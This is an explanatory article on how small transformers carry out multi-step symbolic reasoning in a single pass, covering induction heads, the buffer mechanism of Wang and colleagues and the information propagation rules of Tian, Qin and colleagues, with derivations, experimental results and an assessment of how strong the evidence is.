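# How transformers carry out symbolic reasoning: proposed rules of information propagation and the evidence for them

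## The tasks, the transformer and what would count as an explanation

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Almost all large language models are transformers. Anyone who has a transformer's weights can list every multiplication it performs, but the list does not explain the procedure that gets the network from a question to its answer. Symbolic reasoning tasks make the problem of finding that procedure small enough to study. In these tasks, the input gives a few facts in arbitrary symbols, and the answer follows only from combining several of them.

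In a simple example, a model receives the facts B→C, A→B and C→D, in that order, and must find what lies three steps from A. The input is B C A B C D A, where each of the first three pairs is a fact and the final A, the query token, marks the starting point. The input omits the number of steps because researchers train each model for one fixed number. A person would find the fact that starts with A to get B, then the fact that starts with B to get C, then the fact that starts with C to get D. Each look-up needs the result of the previous one, and the facts are not listed in the order they are used.

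A trained transformer can output D straight after the final A in a single pass, meaning that it runs the input through its layers once and writes no intermediate steps. The network presumably retrieves B and C during this pass. It might follow one fact in each layer, join A→B and B→C into A→C at one position while other positions join other facts, or work backwards from the possible endpoints. It could also answer correctly without any reasoning by always outputting the end of the chain, because D is the only symbol here that ends a fact and starts none. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 21-token inputs for its three-step task, made up of ten facts and a query, so the answer can lie in mid-chain, where this shortcut fails.

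### What happens inside a layer

The symbols in the input are tokens. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden dimension. In the three-layer models that Tian and colleagues trained, this length ranges from 64 to 1,024. The network adds a vector encoding the token's position to each token's vector, so an A in third place and an A in seventh place start with different vectors. This leaves one vector per position, and each layer updates all of them at once.

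Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the row vector at position $i$. Three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i = x_iW^q$, a key $k_i = x_iW^k$ and a value $v_i = x_iW^v$. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns a position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad x_i' = x_i+\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W^o$$

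Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $W^o$ is a fourth learned matrix. Softmax exaggerates differences, so scores of 5, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. When $a_{ij}$ is close to 1, position $i$ "attends to" position $j$ and receives that position's value and almost nothing else.

The sums in the formula stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In B C A B C D A, the second token of A→B can therefore receive information from B→C, which precedes it, but not from C→D, which follows it. The query token comes last, so it can receive information from every fact, whatever their order. The order of the facts affects which of them can combine and at which positions.

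The formula also contains $x_i$ by itself, before the sum. This term is the residual connection, which means that attention adds to what a position already holds instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as a communication channel, in which anything a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. They also point out that the product $W^{qk}=W^qW^{k\mathsf T}$ determines where a position attends and, independently, the product $W^{vo}=W^vW^o$ determines what it receives from there. Much of the work on symbolic reasoning consists of interpreting these two products or choosing them by hand.

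After attention, a feedforward network transforms each position's vector separately, using the same weights at every position, and adds the result to that vector. It cannot move information between positions. Most transformers also rescale the vectors between these operations and run several attention operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer. Tian and colleagues use one head per layer. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the answer. Information computed at other positions can affect the answer only if attention has moved it to the last position by then.

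### One step: the induction head

The simplest case takes a single step. Given A B … A, with any other text in between, the answer is B. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with at most two layers and no feedforward networks. In the two-layer models, they found attention heads that produce this answer and named them induction heads.

In the earlier layer, B's position attends to the position just before it and copies the token there, A. The residual connection preserves B's own token, so the position now holds both. They stay distinguishable because the copied A has gone through $W^{vo}$ and so lies in a different part of the vector. In the later layer, the final A forms its query from its own token, while the keys come from the copied tokens. B's position gets a high score because its copied token is A. The earlier A's position does not, because its copied token is whatever came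 before it. Attention then copies B to the last position, and the readout gives B.

The condition for this to work is short. Write $a$ and $b$ for the vectors of the two tokens, $W_0$ for the earlier layer's $W^{vo}$ and $M$ for the later layer's $W^{qk}$. B's position holds $aW_0+b$, so the final A scores it at

$$aM(aW_0+b)^{\mathsf T}=a\,MW_0^{\mathsf T}a^{\mathsf T}+a\,M\,b^{\mathsf T}.$$

If $MW_0^{\mathsf T}$ equals the identity matrix, the first term is the dot product of $a$ with itself, which is 1 if $a$ has unit length. The second term is close to 0 if the vectors are random and high-dimensional, because such vectors are nearly perpendicular. In practice $MW_0^{\mathsf T}$ has to be a large multiple of the identity, because a score of 1 against six scores of 0 gets only 31% of the attention. This is called same-token matching, where one position attends to another because both hold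 the same token. The condition doesn't depend on which token that is, so a network that meets it can match any token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains why an induction head needs more than one layer. The head has to choose a position by the token before it, but within a single layer an attention score depends only on the two positions involved. An earlier layer must therefore have brought the preceding token over. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key blended a position's own key with its predecessor's, which supplies the missing information without a second layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text to predict later text, which they had done little of before.

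In the jumbled-facts task, the first layer's job is slightly different. It must pair odd and even positions, so that only the second token of each fact copies the token before it. If every token copied its predecessor, the A in third place of B C A B C D A would copy the C before it, and the network would record a fact C→A that isn't in the input. Position vectors make this pairing easy, since the matching can depend on position alone.

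| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | C | A | B | C | D | A |
| Held after pairing | B | B, C | A | A, B | C | C, D | A |

In the next layer, the query token at the last position matches the copied A at position 4 and receives B, which is one reasoning step. It cannot receive C in the same way in that layer, because it has no B to match with until the layer has finished. Reaching C requires either another layer or some other position that has already joined A→B to B→C.

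### Why the symbols are arbitrary

A question such as "Who is this singer's mother?" tests reasoning only if the network has not stored the answer, and with ordinary text nobody can be sure of that. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, collects cases in which models link the first item of a chain directly to the last and skip the items between. Using arbitrary symbols removes most of the risk that the answer is already stored. Elhage and colleagues did this to check their induction heads. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that statistical patterns in English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

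*The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a strict separation between training and test facts. Its tokens are the numbers from 20 to 100, used only as labels. A pair may occur as a fact in training only if the second number minus the first leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5. In the test, the remainder must be 2 or 3. For example, 41 42 can occur in training, but 41 43 can occur only in the test. Since none of the test facts appear in training, a model that answers correctly must have taken them from the input. Tian and colleagues use the same split.

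In a harder version of the test, the token one step before the answer comes from outside the range and is between 0 and 19 or between 101 and 120. Training never updated that token's vector, so it still has its random initial values. A stored table of tokens therefore can't help with it, but same-token matching should work as well as it does for other tokens.

The split rules out only shortcuts that rely on remembering which symbols go together. A network can also exploit the layout of the problems. Pan and colleagues describe a study of arithmetic in which models had learned to treat all operations as if their order made no difference. This worked on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. This is why the premises in these tasks appear in jumbled order.

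### One pass, or many

Chain of thought is the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before the answer. Given B C A B C D A, the model writes B, which is added to the end of the input. The network then runs again from the bottom layer, with B as the last token, and writes C. A third run gives D. Each run only has to complete one step, so the induction head is enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that a transformer with two layers can follow a chain of any length in this way.

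In a single pass, a transformer must fit every dependent look-up into a fixed number of layers. The proposed mechanisms differ largely in how many steps they allow for a given number of layers. Wang and colleagues call reasoning within a single pass vertical thinking and reasoning across several passes horizontal thinking. Pan and colleagues call them implicit and explicit reasoning.

The difference showed up in the large models of 2024. Wang and colleagues gave three of them eight jumbled facts and a four-step question, nine times each, and asked for only the answer. GPT-4o was right twice, GPT-4 once and Claude 3 Opus never. With chain of thought, all three could solve the same problem, so their failures cannot come from misunderstanding the task. These models are long out of date, though, and one puzzle is a tiny sample.

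### Kinds of evidence

Accuracy is the weakest evidence for a mechanism, because a model could reach the answer D on unfamiliar facts by different mechanisms. Accuracy is more useful when researchers break it down, for instance by the order of the facts, and an account predicts which orders the model will fail on.

Attention patterns are the weights $a_{ij}$ for a given input. If the query token attends to position 4 in the example above, that fits the induction account, but it doesn't show what information moved from that position or whether the answer depended on it. Experiments reviewed in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) changed attention patterns drastically without changing the predictions.

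In decoding, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover an intermediate result such as C from the vector at the last position. If the probe succeeds, C is present there, but the network may not be using it. C was already in the input, and a position that attended evenly to everything before it would carry a trace of every token. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the general distinction between information that a network represents and information that it uses, citing language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require.

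Structure in the weights has the advantage of not depending on particular inputs. If $MW_0^{\mathsf T}$ is close to a multiple of the identity, the network can match every token, including ones no experimenter has tried. Elhage and colleagues looked for such structure in their two-layer models by examining the eigenvalues of the matrices that govern matching and copying. Positive eigenvalues suggest that a token tends to favour itself, and the induction heads had extremely positive ones in both matrices. Elhage and colleagues also warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy. Finding a suitable matrix does not show how much the network relies on it, especially when feedforward networks come in between.

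Interventions directly test what a model relies on. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component and observes what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, the researcher replaces part of the model's internal state during one run with a state from another. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction that normally comes with more preceding text. They had no ablations for their largest models, and they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement in those models as correlational.

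Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank such evidence by what it can establish. Decoding establishes an association, while an intervention establishes how a particular change affects the output under the conditions of the test. Even an intervention does not show that the component is *the* mechanism. Hu and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. If accuracy drops when a head is removed, many different roles for that head would explain the drop. Later components can also partly compensate for the loss, which hides the head's role. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), an effect that appears under only one type of intervention may be a side effect of that intervention.

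In the best experiments, researchers therefore predict a specific new answer. Suppose the input also contains the fact E→F, and a researcher replaces the network's internal representation of C with that of E just before the last step. If the network is following facts one at a time, its answer should change from D to F, which random damage would hardly ever cause.

### Three different claims

Papers on this subject make claims of three kinds, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

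One claim is that a transformer *can* work in a certain way. The proof is a construction, a set of weights chosen by hand that makes the transformer work that way. Tian and colleagues give one for their account. It relies on a theorem that a sufficiently large feedforward network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, which guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. A construction does refute the claim that the architecture rules the method out.

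Another claim is that a trained transformer *does* work that way. This claim needs evidence from inside the trained model, ideally from its weights and from interventions, and it applies primarily to that model, with its size and training data. There is strong evidence of this kind for induction heads in small models.

The most demanding claim is that no rival account fits the evidence as well. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available observations. Even the one-step task has such a set. Elhage and colleagues mention in passing a second way to build an induction head, by arithmetic on positions. The final A can attend to the earlier A, copy its *position*, and in the next layer attend to the position after it. Like the first method, this takes two layers and gives B for every choice of tokens, and the final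 A attends to exactly the same place in the second layer. This method is possible in any network that adds position vectors to its input, as the models of Wang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues do.

We can tell the two versions apart by erasing the copied A from B's position after the first layer. Same-token matching on copied tokens should then fail, while the positional version should still work. With three steps, there are many more ways to divide the work among layers and positions, so there are more alternative explanations to rule out. This is one reason Tian and colleagues can propose detailed rules and still write that the intrinsic mechanism "remains widely open".

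## One reasoning step per layer: the buffer mechanism

An induction head takes one step. A transformer could take more by repeating the procedure in later layers. Once the query token has received B, the next layer uses B to find C, and so on. But by then the last position holds A, B and whatever else attention has brought along, all added into one vector, and the next layer has to match on B alone. Wang and colleagues propose that transformers do this by keeping each item in its own buffer, a part of the vector that a particular weight matrix marks out. They call this the buffer mechanism.

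The work exists in three versions. The first, *Towards Understanding How Transformer Perform Multi-step Reasoning with Matching Operation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), described the process without the term "buffer" and included some experiments that the October 2024 revision leaves out. The final version, *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Both 2024 versions contain a first draft of the propagation rules, which Tian and colleagues later developed to describe how many positions can combine facts at once. Zhi-Qin John Xu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of both this work and the work by Tian and colleagues.

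### Two steps in three layers

Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer model with one attention head per layer on 200,000 two-step problems. Each problem has six two-token facts and a query token, for a total of 13 tokens. The hidden dimension is 400, and queries, keys and values have length 64. The shorter input B C A B C D A is enough to follow the process. The task is to take two steps from A, so the answer is C.

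Write $[A]$ for the vector of token A, and $W^{vo(l)}$ for the matrix that attention applies to whatever it copies in layer $l$, counting layers from 0. Layer 0 does the odd-even pairing, after which position 4 holds

$$[A]W^{vo(0)}+[B]$$

The attention pattern in this layer depends almost entirely on position vectors. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the attention from those vectors alone, the pattern hardly changed.

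In layer 1, the final A matches the copied A at position 4. Attention copies everything that position 4 holds, so the last position now contains

$$[A]+[B]W^{vo(1)}+[A]W^{vo(0)}W^{vo(1)}.$$

The network needs only the middle term for this problem, so the extra copy of A takes up room in the vector without being useful.

In layer 2, the last position matches its B with the copied B at position 2, which holds $[B]W^{vo(0)}+[C]$. This match adds $[C]W^{vo(2)}$ and another copy of B to the last position. The readout matrix then turns $[C]W^{vo(2)}$ into a high score for C.

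Each layer after the first adds one step at the last position, so the reasoning is serial. A model with $L$ layers can take $L-1$ steps in this way.

### How one vector can hold several items

Adding vectors together normally loses information: someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot recover them. Wang and colleagues prove a lemma about when recovery is possible. Suppose that two positions each hold $n$ items, with a different matrix applied to each item:

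$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_iW_i,\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_iW_i$$

Let every entry of these vectors and matrices come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d_m$, where $d_m$ is the hidden dimension. Then, for long vectors,

$$xW_i^{\mathsf T}\approx a_i,\qquad (xW_i^{\mathsf T})\cdot(yW_j^{\mathsf T})\approx a_i\cdot b_j.$$

The error is of order $\sqrt{n/d_m}$ in each entry of the first formula and of order $n/\sqrt{d_m}$ in the second.

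In the first formula, multiplying by $W_i^{\mathsf T}$ recovers $a_i$ from its buffer because $W_iW_i^{\mathsf T}$ is close to the identity matrix. Each diagonal entry of that product is the sum of $d_m$ squares that average $1/d_m$, so it is about 1, and the other entries average 0. For any other item $a_j$, the product $W_jW_i^{\mathsf T}$ is another random matrix, so that item turns into noise.

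With three items and a hidden dimension of 400, the error in each entry is about $\sqrt{3/400}\approx0.09$, which is larger than the typical size of an entry, $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. The individual entries of the recovered vector are therefore mostly noise. But the network only has to recognize which token the vector stands for, and a dot product combines the evidence from all 400 entries. The recovered vector's dot product with the right token's vector is about 1, give or take 0.09, and its dot product with any other token's vector is close to 0.

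The second formula is for attention, which compares an item in one noisy sum with an item in another. The error is about $3/\sqrt{400}=0.15$, or about 0.19 with the smaller terms from the proof that the order-of-magnitude estimate leaves out. Two copies of the same token still score about 1 and two different tokens about 0, so the network can usually tell them apart. But doubling the number of items doubles the error, and offsetting that takes four times as many dimensions.

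The lemma applies to random, independent matrices. Training adjusts all of a network's matrices together, so they may not stay independent. Wang and colleagues list the lack of in-depth theoretical analysis as a limitation.

### Why matching should work for unseen tokens

For the last position to take its next step, its newest item has to find the fact that starts with the same token. Call that token's vector $b$. In layer $l$, for $l\ge2$, the last position holds it as $bW^{vo(l-1)}$, because the previous layer delivered it. The fact's second position holds it as $bW^{vo(0)}$, because layer 0 copied it there. Apart from the usual scaling, these two items contribute

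$$bW^{vo(l-1)}\,W^{qk(l)}\,W^{vo(0)\mathsf T}b^{\mathsf T}=b\,\mathrm{Ker}^{(l)}\,b^{\mathsf T}$$

to the attention score. Wang and colleagues call the product of the three matrices the kernel. In layer 1, the starting token is still in its original form, so the first factor drops out and $\mathrm{Ker}^{(1)}=W^{qk(1)}W^{vo(0)\mathsf T}$. This is the matrix that has to be close to the identity in an induction head.

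A kernel close to the identity lets every token match its own copy, as with induction heads. The untrained vector of an unseen token should therefore work as well as a trained one.

In the trained model, both kernels have a visible diagonal, and in the May 2024 version, Wang and colleagues describe them as behaving like a noisy identity matrix. When they plotted the query-key matrix $W^{qk(1)}$ by itself, they found no apparent structure. The diagonal appears only when this matrix is multiplied by the previous layer's copying matrix, so examining each layer's attention weights separately would miss it.

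These kernels cannot equal the identity. Queries and keys have length 64, which limits the kernel's rank to 64, whereas a 400-by-400 identity matrix has rank 400. Matching can still work at rank 64. A matrix that preserved 64 random directions and erased the other 336 would give a random unit vector a score of about 0.16 against itself and typically 0.02 against another, a ratio of eight to one. Such a matrix would also look like a noisy identity.

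### Evidence from trained models

The October 2024 model of Wang and colleagues scored 100% on problems made of facts that never occurred in training. It scored over 82% when the token one step before the answer was unseen. Layer 2 has to match this token, so the harder problems mainly test $\mathrm{Ker}^{(2)}$. Choosing the second token of a fact at random would be correct about one time in six.

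The remaining errors, up to 18%, also need explaining, because perfect same-token matching would work equally well on familiar and unseen tokens. Weaker matching scores may be the cause. In a measurement from the May 2024 version, the scores of untrained tokens in the first matching layer had the same pattern as those of trained tokens but were only about half as large. Halving a score can greatly reduce the attention it gets. For example, against six scores of 0, a score of 5 gets 96% of the attention and a score of 2.5 gets 67%.

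To follow the mechanism during training, Wang and colleagues define two measures. The matching score compares every token in a sample with every other through the kernel, applies softmax, and averages the weight that each token gives to itself. A score of 1 means that every token picks out its own copy. The kernel score measures how much of the kernel lies on its diagonal:

$$\text{kernel score}=\frac{n\,\mathrm{Trace}(\mathrm{Ker}^{(l)})}{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Ker}^{(l)}_{ij}}$$

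Here $n$ is the number of rows. An identity matrix scores $n$, and a matrix with the same number everywhere scores 1. The denominator adds entries with their signs, so positive and negative noise can cancel, and a high kernel score does not guarantee a clean diagonal. The matching score is therefore the better guide.

Both scores rose as accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model "indeed employs the buffer mechanism", which goes somewhat further than the evidence. Many things change together while a network learns, and a score that rises alongside accuracy need not cause it. The kernels also leave out the feedforward networks. When Wang and colleagues included them in the matching matrices, the largest values stayed on the diagonal in most cases. This is reassuring about the matrices, but it doesn't show whether the model would still answer correctly without the feedforward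 networks. Neither 2024 version reports an experiment that replaces B in its buffer with another token and checks for the corresponding change in the answer. The structure in the weights and the success on unseen tokens make same-token matching very plausible in this model, but it is less certain that this matching alone produces the answers.

The evidence from a real language model is much weaker and justifies little more than further study. In the May 2024 version, Wang and colleagues calculated a matching score for every attention head in Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, and found the highest scores in layers 5 to 20. They then gave Phi-3 a single two-step problem, roughly traced the information through its attention patterns, and found that the reasoning took place within the same range of layers. But they warn that their formula does not represent the flow of information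 accurately when a layer has several heads, and that a more precise method needs further research. The formula also pairs each head only with the copying done in the layer immediately before it, although in a deep model a token could stay in the residual connection for many layers before anything matched it.

### A training method based on the buffers

If kernels close to the identity allow a model to handle new facts, then pushing kernels toward the identity should help a model that is failing to learn. Wang and colleagues tried this on a three-layer model with only 30,000 training problems, too few for it to learn the two-step task.

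Other researchers had already helped transformers with one-step tasks by adding multiples of the identity matrix, $\alpha I$ to $W^{qk}$ and $\beta I$ to $W^{vo}$, where the network learns the numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. On the buffer account, this should cause trouble with several steps. After the odd-even pairing, B's position would hold

$$[A]W^{vo(0)}+\beta[A]+[B],$$

so A and B would share a buffer. Wang and colleagues therefore add fixed random matrices instead:

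$$W^{qk(l)}+\alpha^{(l)}Z^{(l-1)},\qquad W^{vo(l)}+\beta^{(l)}Z^{(l)}$$

The extra copy of A is now $\beta^{(0)}[A]Z^{(0)}$, which sits in a new buffer and does not affect B's. The three-layer model gains only six trainable numbers, one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$ per layer.

The random matrices made the failing model generalize much better, while the identity matrices had no effect. Wang and colleagues ran each setting from five random starting points. The improvement occurred when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ started with the same sign or when their product started at zero. The algebra of the first kernel shows why the sign should matter. Multiplying out the modified matrices produces the term

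$$\alpha^{(1)}\beta^{(0)}Z^{(0)}Z^{(0)\mathsf T}\approx\alpha^{(1)}\beta^{(0)}I.$$

This pushes the kernel towards the identity when the signs are the same, and makes each token attend less to its own copy when they are opposite. The second kernel gets no such direct push, because in Wang and colleagues' formulas the added matrices multiply to another random matrix. Any help with the second step must be indirect, perhaps because the model learns the first step sooner.

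Wang and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. They trained it on half a million three-step problems from PrOntoQA, a collection of artificial true-or-false reasoning questions. With the random matrices, GPT-2 needed 75% fewer training iterations to generalize. They then inserted random tokens into the test questions to see whether the models depended on the exact layout. The random-matrix version was as stable as ordinary GPT-2, and the identity version was the least stable. They later reported improvements on seven reasoning datasets, including LogicAsker and LogicInference, using only 132 trainable parameters.

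A successful training aid is indirect evidence for a mechanism, because a network that makes good use of ready-made buffers might still solve the problem in some other way without them. The small-model experiment is more informative, because the theory gave a reason to expect random matrices to succeed where identity matrices fail, and general benefits of extra weights would not obviously depend on the sign of $\alpha\beta$. Full rank alone does not explain the improvement, since identity matrices also have full rank and did not help. This counts against the explanation that the added matrices simply widen a bottleneck in the model's own copying matrices, which have rank 64 at most.

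The 2024 results for GPT-2 cover training speed and robustness, not what happened inside the model. A further test would be to add *unrelated* random matrices to $W^{qk}$ and $W^{vo}$. Their product would no longer be close to the identity, so the benefit should shrink or disappear if the buffer account is right.

### Which models learn to match

Whether a model learns same-token matching at all depends on how its training begins. In the May 2024 version, Wang and colleagues drew the initial weights uniformly from the range

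$$\left[-\left(\frac{6}{m_{\text{in}}}\right)^{\gamma},\ \left(\frac{6}{m_{\text{in}}}\right)^{\gamma}\right],$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to a weight matrix. They compared $\gamma=0.3$, 0.5 and 1. They also varied the position of LayerNorm, the operation that rescales each vector. It can come before the attention and feedforward operations (pre-LayerNorm) or after them (post-LayerNorm).

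The main text reverses the labels, calling $\gamma=0.3$ small initialization and $\gamma=1$ large. With 400 inputs, the weights reach about 0.28 in size for $\gamma=0.3$ but only 0.015 for $\gamma=1$. The labels are correct in an appendix to the same version and in the table below, which gives percent accuracy on test problems.

| Task | LayerNorm | Large weights (γ = 0.3) | Default (γ = 0.5) | Small weights (γ = 1) |
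|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a fixed number of steps | before | 15.84 | 19.33 | 20.09 |
| | after | 34.75 | 91.97 | 100 |
| Find the end of the chain | before | 40.87 | 62.7 | 91.6 |
| | after | 40.14 | 43.73 | 99.99 |
| Take the number of steps stated in the input | before | 48.69 | 23.56 | 100 |
| | after | 99.96 | 99.88 | 100 |

All 18 models reached at least 98.6% on their training problems, so the models with low figures learned those problems but not a method that carries over to new facts. Small initial weights gave the best result in every row.

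The text's other claim, that post-LayerNorm helps significantly, holds less generally. It made a large difference when the number of steps was fixed. When the task was to find the end of the chain, post-LayerNorm helped only with small weights and was 19 percentage points worse with default weights. The October 2024 revision also weakens the claim, because its three-layer model has LayerNorm *before* each operation and still scored 100% on held-out facts, though with a different training schedule and slightly longer inputs. The position of LayerNorm therefore seems to affect how easily a model learns the task under given conditions, rather than whether it can learn it at all.

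Wang and colleagues compared matching scores across these settings for the fixed-step task. The model with small weights and post-LayerNorm had high scores in both matching layers, while the others had a low score in at least one. The researchers infer that the others relied more on memorization in their feedforward networks. This comparison links matching to generalization across separately trained models, not just over the course of one model's training. However, memorization is a poor explanation for the default model with post-LayerNorm, which answered 92% of test problems correctly even though none of the test facts occurred in training. If its matching score was also low, then either the score misses some forms of matching or the model used another method.

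Initial weights can also change where the reasoning happens. When the input states the number of steps, its last two tokens are the starting token and that number. With post-LayerNorm, models with default initial weights tended to do the matching at the starting token's position, while those with small initial weights tended to do it at the last position. Both solved nearly all the test problems. A trace of one trained network may therefore not describe another with the same architecture and task.

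### The limit of L − 1 steps

The buffer mechanism does not stop at two steps. To show this, Wang and colleagues chose the weights of an eight-layer model by hand. Its copying matrices $W^{vo(l)}$ are untrained random matrices, and its feedforward networks have zero weights, so attention and the residual connection do everything. In layer 0, the key matrix is built from position vectors, so that each even position attends to the odd one before it. From layer 2 on, the query and key matrices are

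$$W^{q(l)}=W^{vo(l-1)\mathsf T},\qquad W^{k(l)}=W^{vo(0)\mathsf T}.$$

The query matrix reads the buffer that the previous layer filled, and the key matrix reads the copied first token of each fact. Layer 1 uses the same key matrix but the identity as its query matrix, because the starting token is still in its original form.

This model took seven steps in a single pass. It gave the right answer with the facts in natural, reversed and random order, and with irrelevant tokens among them. Because the model was constructed rather than trained, it shows only that serial reasoning over $L-1$ steps is possible. Its hidden dimension is 10,000, 25 times that of the trained model, which reduces the matching error for three items per position from about 0.15 to 0.03.

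Chain of thought removes the limit by reusing the same buffers. In a single pass, each new result needs a new buffer at the last position, so B goes into the buffer for $W^{vo(1)}$ and C into the buffer for $W^{vo(2)}$. If the model writes B out instead, B becomes the last input token, and the next pass needs only the odd-even pairing and $\mathrm{Ker}^{(1)}$ to find C. Two layers are therefore enough for a chain of any length.

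The odd-even pairing does no harm here. After B C A B C D A, the model writes B at position 8, so layer 0 copies the A from position 7 into it, which only records A→B a second time. No position has to hold more than two tokens during matching, however long the chain, so noise does not build up as it would in a deep single pass. Wang and colleagues support this account with a worked diagram but report no accuracy for a trained two-layer model.

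When a model doesn't write out its steps, the limit applies only if the last position does all the reasoning. In the May 2024 version, Wang and colleagues had already traced a four-layer model that completed four steps in a single pass, one more than the limit, because other positions were combining facts at the same time.

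## Trained small transformers compared with the propagation rules

A transformer can take more than $L-1$ steps if it reasons in parallel, with many positions combining facts in the same layer. The propagation rules describe how this could work. The first layer joins the two tokens of each fact. In every later layer, a position receives everything held by any earlier position that shares a token with it, so joined facts form longer and longer stretches of the chain. Each layer can at least double the length of these stretches, and can triple it where a stretch's neighbours on both sides come earlier in the input. The last position adds one stretch to its own steps in every layer after the first. A model with $L$ layers can therefore always complete $1+2+4+\cdots+2^{L-2}=2^{L-1}-1$ steps in a single pass, and up to $1+3+9+\cdots+3^{L-2}=(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ if the facts come in a favourable order.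 This gives one step for two layers, three to four for three layers, and seven to thirteen for four layers.

In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, Tian Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), who proposed the rules, trained small transformers to test whether the models stay within these limits. If the rules are right, a three-layer model should be able to solve every three-step problem, some four-step problems and, except by luck, no five-step problems.

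### Settings and chance levels

The three-step inputs contain 10 facts and the four-step inputs contain 12. The dataset grows fivefold with each extra step, from 1.2 million problems for three steps to 6 million for four and 30 million for five. Qin and colleagues kept a tenth of the data for testing. Each layer's feedforward network has 1,200 hidden units, and most of the models trained for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

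The three-layer model did poorly on three-step reasoning when LayerNorm came after the attention and feedforward operations, and much better when it came before them. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite in their fixed-step experiments of May 2024.

Random guessing is the baseline for judging the low scores. The correct answer is always the second token of some fact, so a network that picked one of those tokens at random would score 10% with 10 facts and 8.3% with 12.

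### One to three steps

With 12 facts in the input, two-layer models scored 100% on one-step reasoning but 8.4%, almost exactly the guessing rate, on two-step reasoning. Under the propagation rules, two layers can carry out at most one step.

Three-layer models could learn three steps, but only if their vectors were long enough:

| Hidden dimension | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
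| Accuracy on three steps (%) | 9.6 | 11.9 | 72.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

A three-layer model that reasoned serially at the last position could complete only two steps, so the 99.6% result rules out that method for these models. Some other position must have combined facts before the last position read them.

A four-layer model has enough layers to do three steps serially. With a hidden dimension of 128, its score approached 100% after only 500 epochs, whereas the three-layer model scored 11.9% at the same dimension. Qin and colleagues guess that this is because parallel reasoning needs a much larger hidden dimension than serial reasoning. The buffer mechanism gives this some support, because when many positions combine facts at once, each holds more items, and the interference between items grows with their number.

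The comparison has two weaknesses. In these models, queries and keys are as long as the hidden dimension, so a wider model can also compare tokens more precisely, and the table does not separate the effect of precision from that of storage. The claim that the four-layer model reasons serially is also based only on its accuracy. A parallel method would also solve three steps in four layers, and an extra layer might make the task easier to learn.

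### Four steps: a prediction about order

The most specific prediction is about how three layers can carry out four reasoning steps. Suppose the facts in the input include A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the query token is A, so the answer is E. After the first layer, the position of each fact's second token holds both of that fact's tokens. In the second layer, the last position matches on A and receives B. In the same layer, the position that holds C and D can receive B from B→C and E from D→E, but only if both facts came earlier in the input, because of the causal mask. In the third layer, the last position matches that position on B and receives E.

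No other position can hold both B and E in time, because the position for B→C reaches at most from A to D and the position for D→E reaches back only to C. The network should therefore succeed if C→D comes after both B→C and D→E, and fail otherwise. The placement of A→B should not matter, since the last position can attend to every fact.

Qin and colleagues compared the two groups of orders on 1,000 sampled sequences, using a model with a hidden dimension of 1,024. Accuracy was about 90% when C→D followed both of its neighbours and about 20% otherwise. This result is the best evidence for the rules. If the model reasoned purely serially at the last position, there would be no such difference, because that position can read the facts in any order. A weaker version of the rules, in which a position combines with only one other position per layer, cannot explain the 90% either, because it allows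 at most three steps in three layers.

C→D is the last of these three facts in two of their six possible orders. A third of randomly ordered inputs are therefore favourable, and overall accuracy should be about

$$\tfrac13\times 90\%+\tfrac23\times 20\%\approx 43\%.$$

The main text gives 46.1% for four steps, and an appendix gives 35–40% for a three-layer model of width 1,024. The figures presumably come from different training runs. The prediction lies between them, but neither figure is precise enough to add much to the ordering test.

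The published comparison has only two groups. Separate scores for all six orders would show whether the four unfavourable ones are equally bad, as the rules imply. Changing only the position of A→B would test the prediction that its position doesn't matter.

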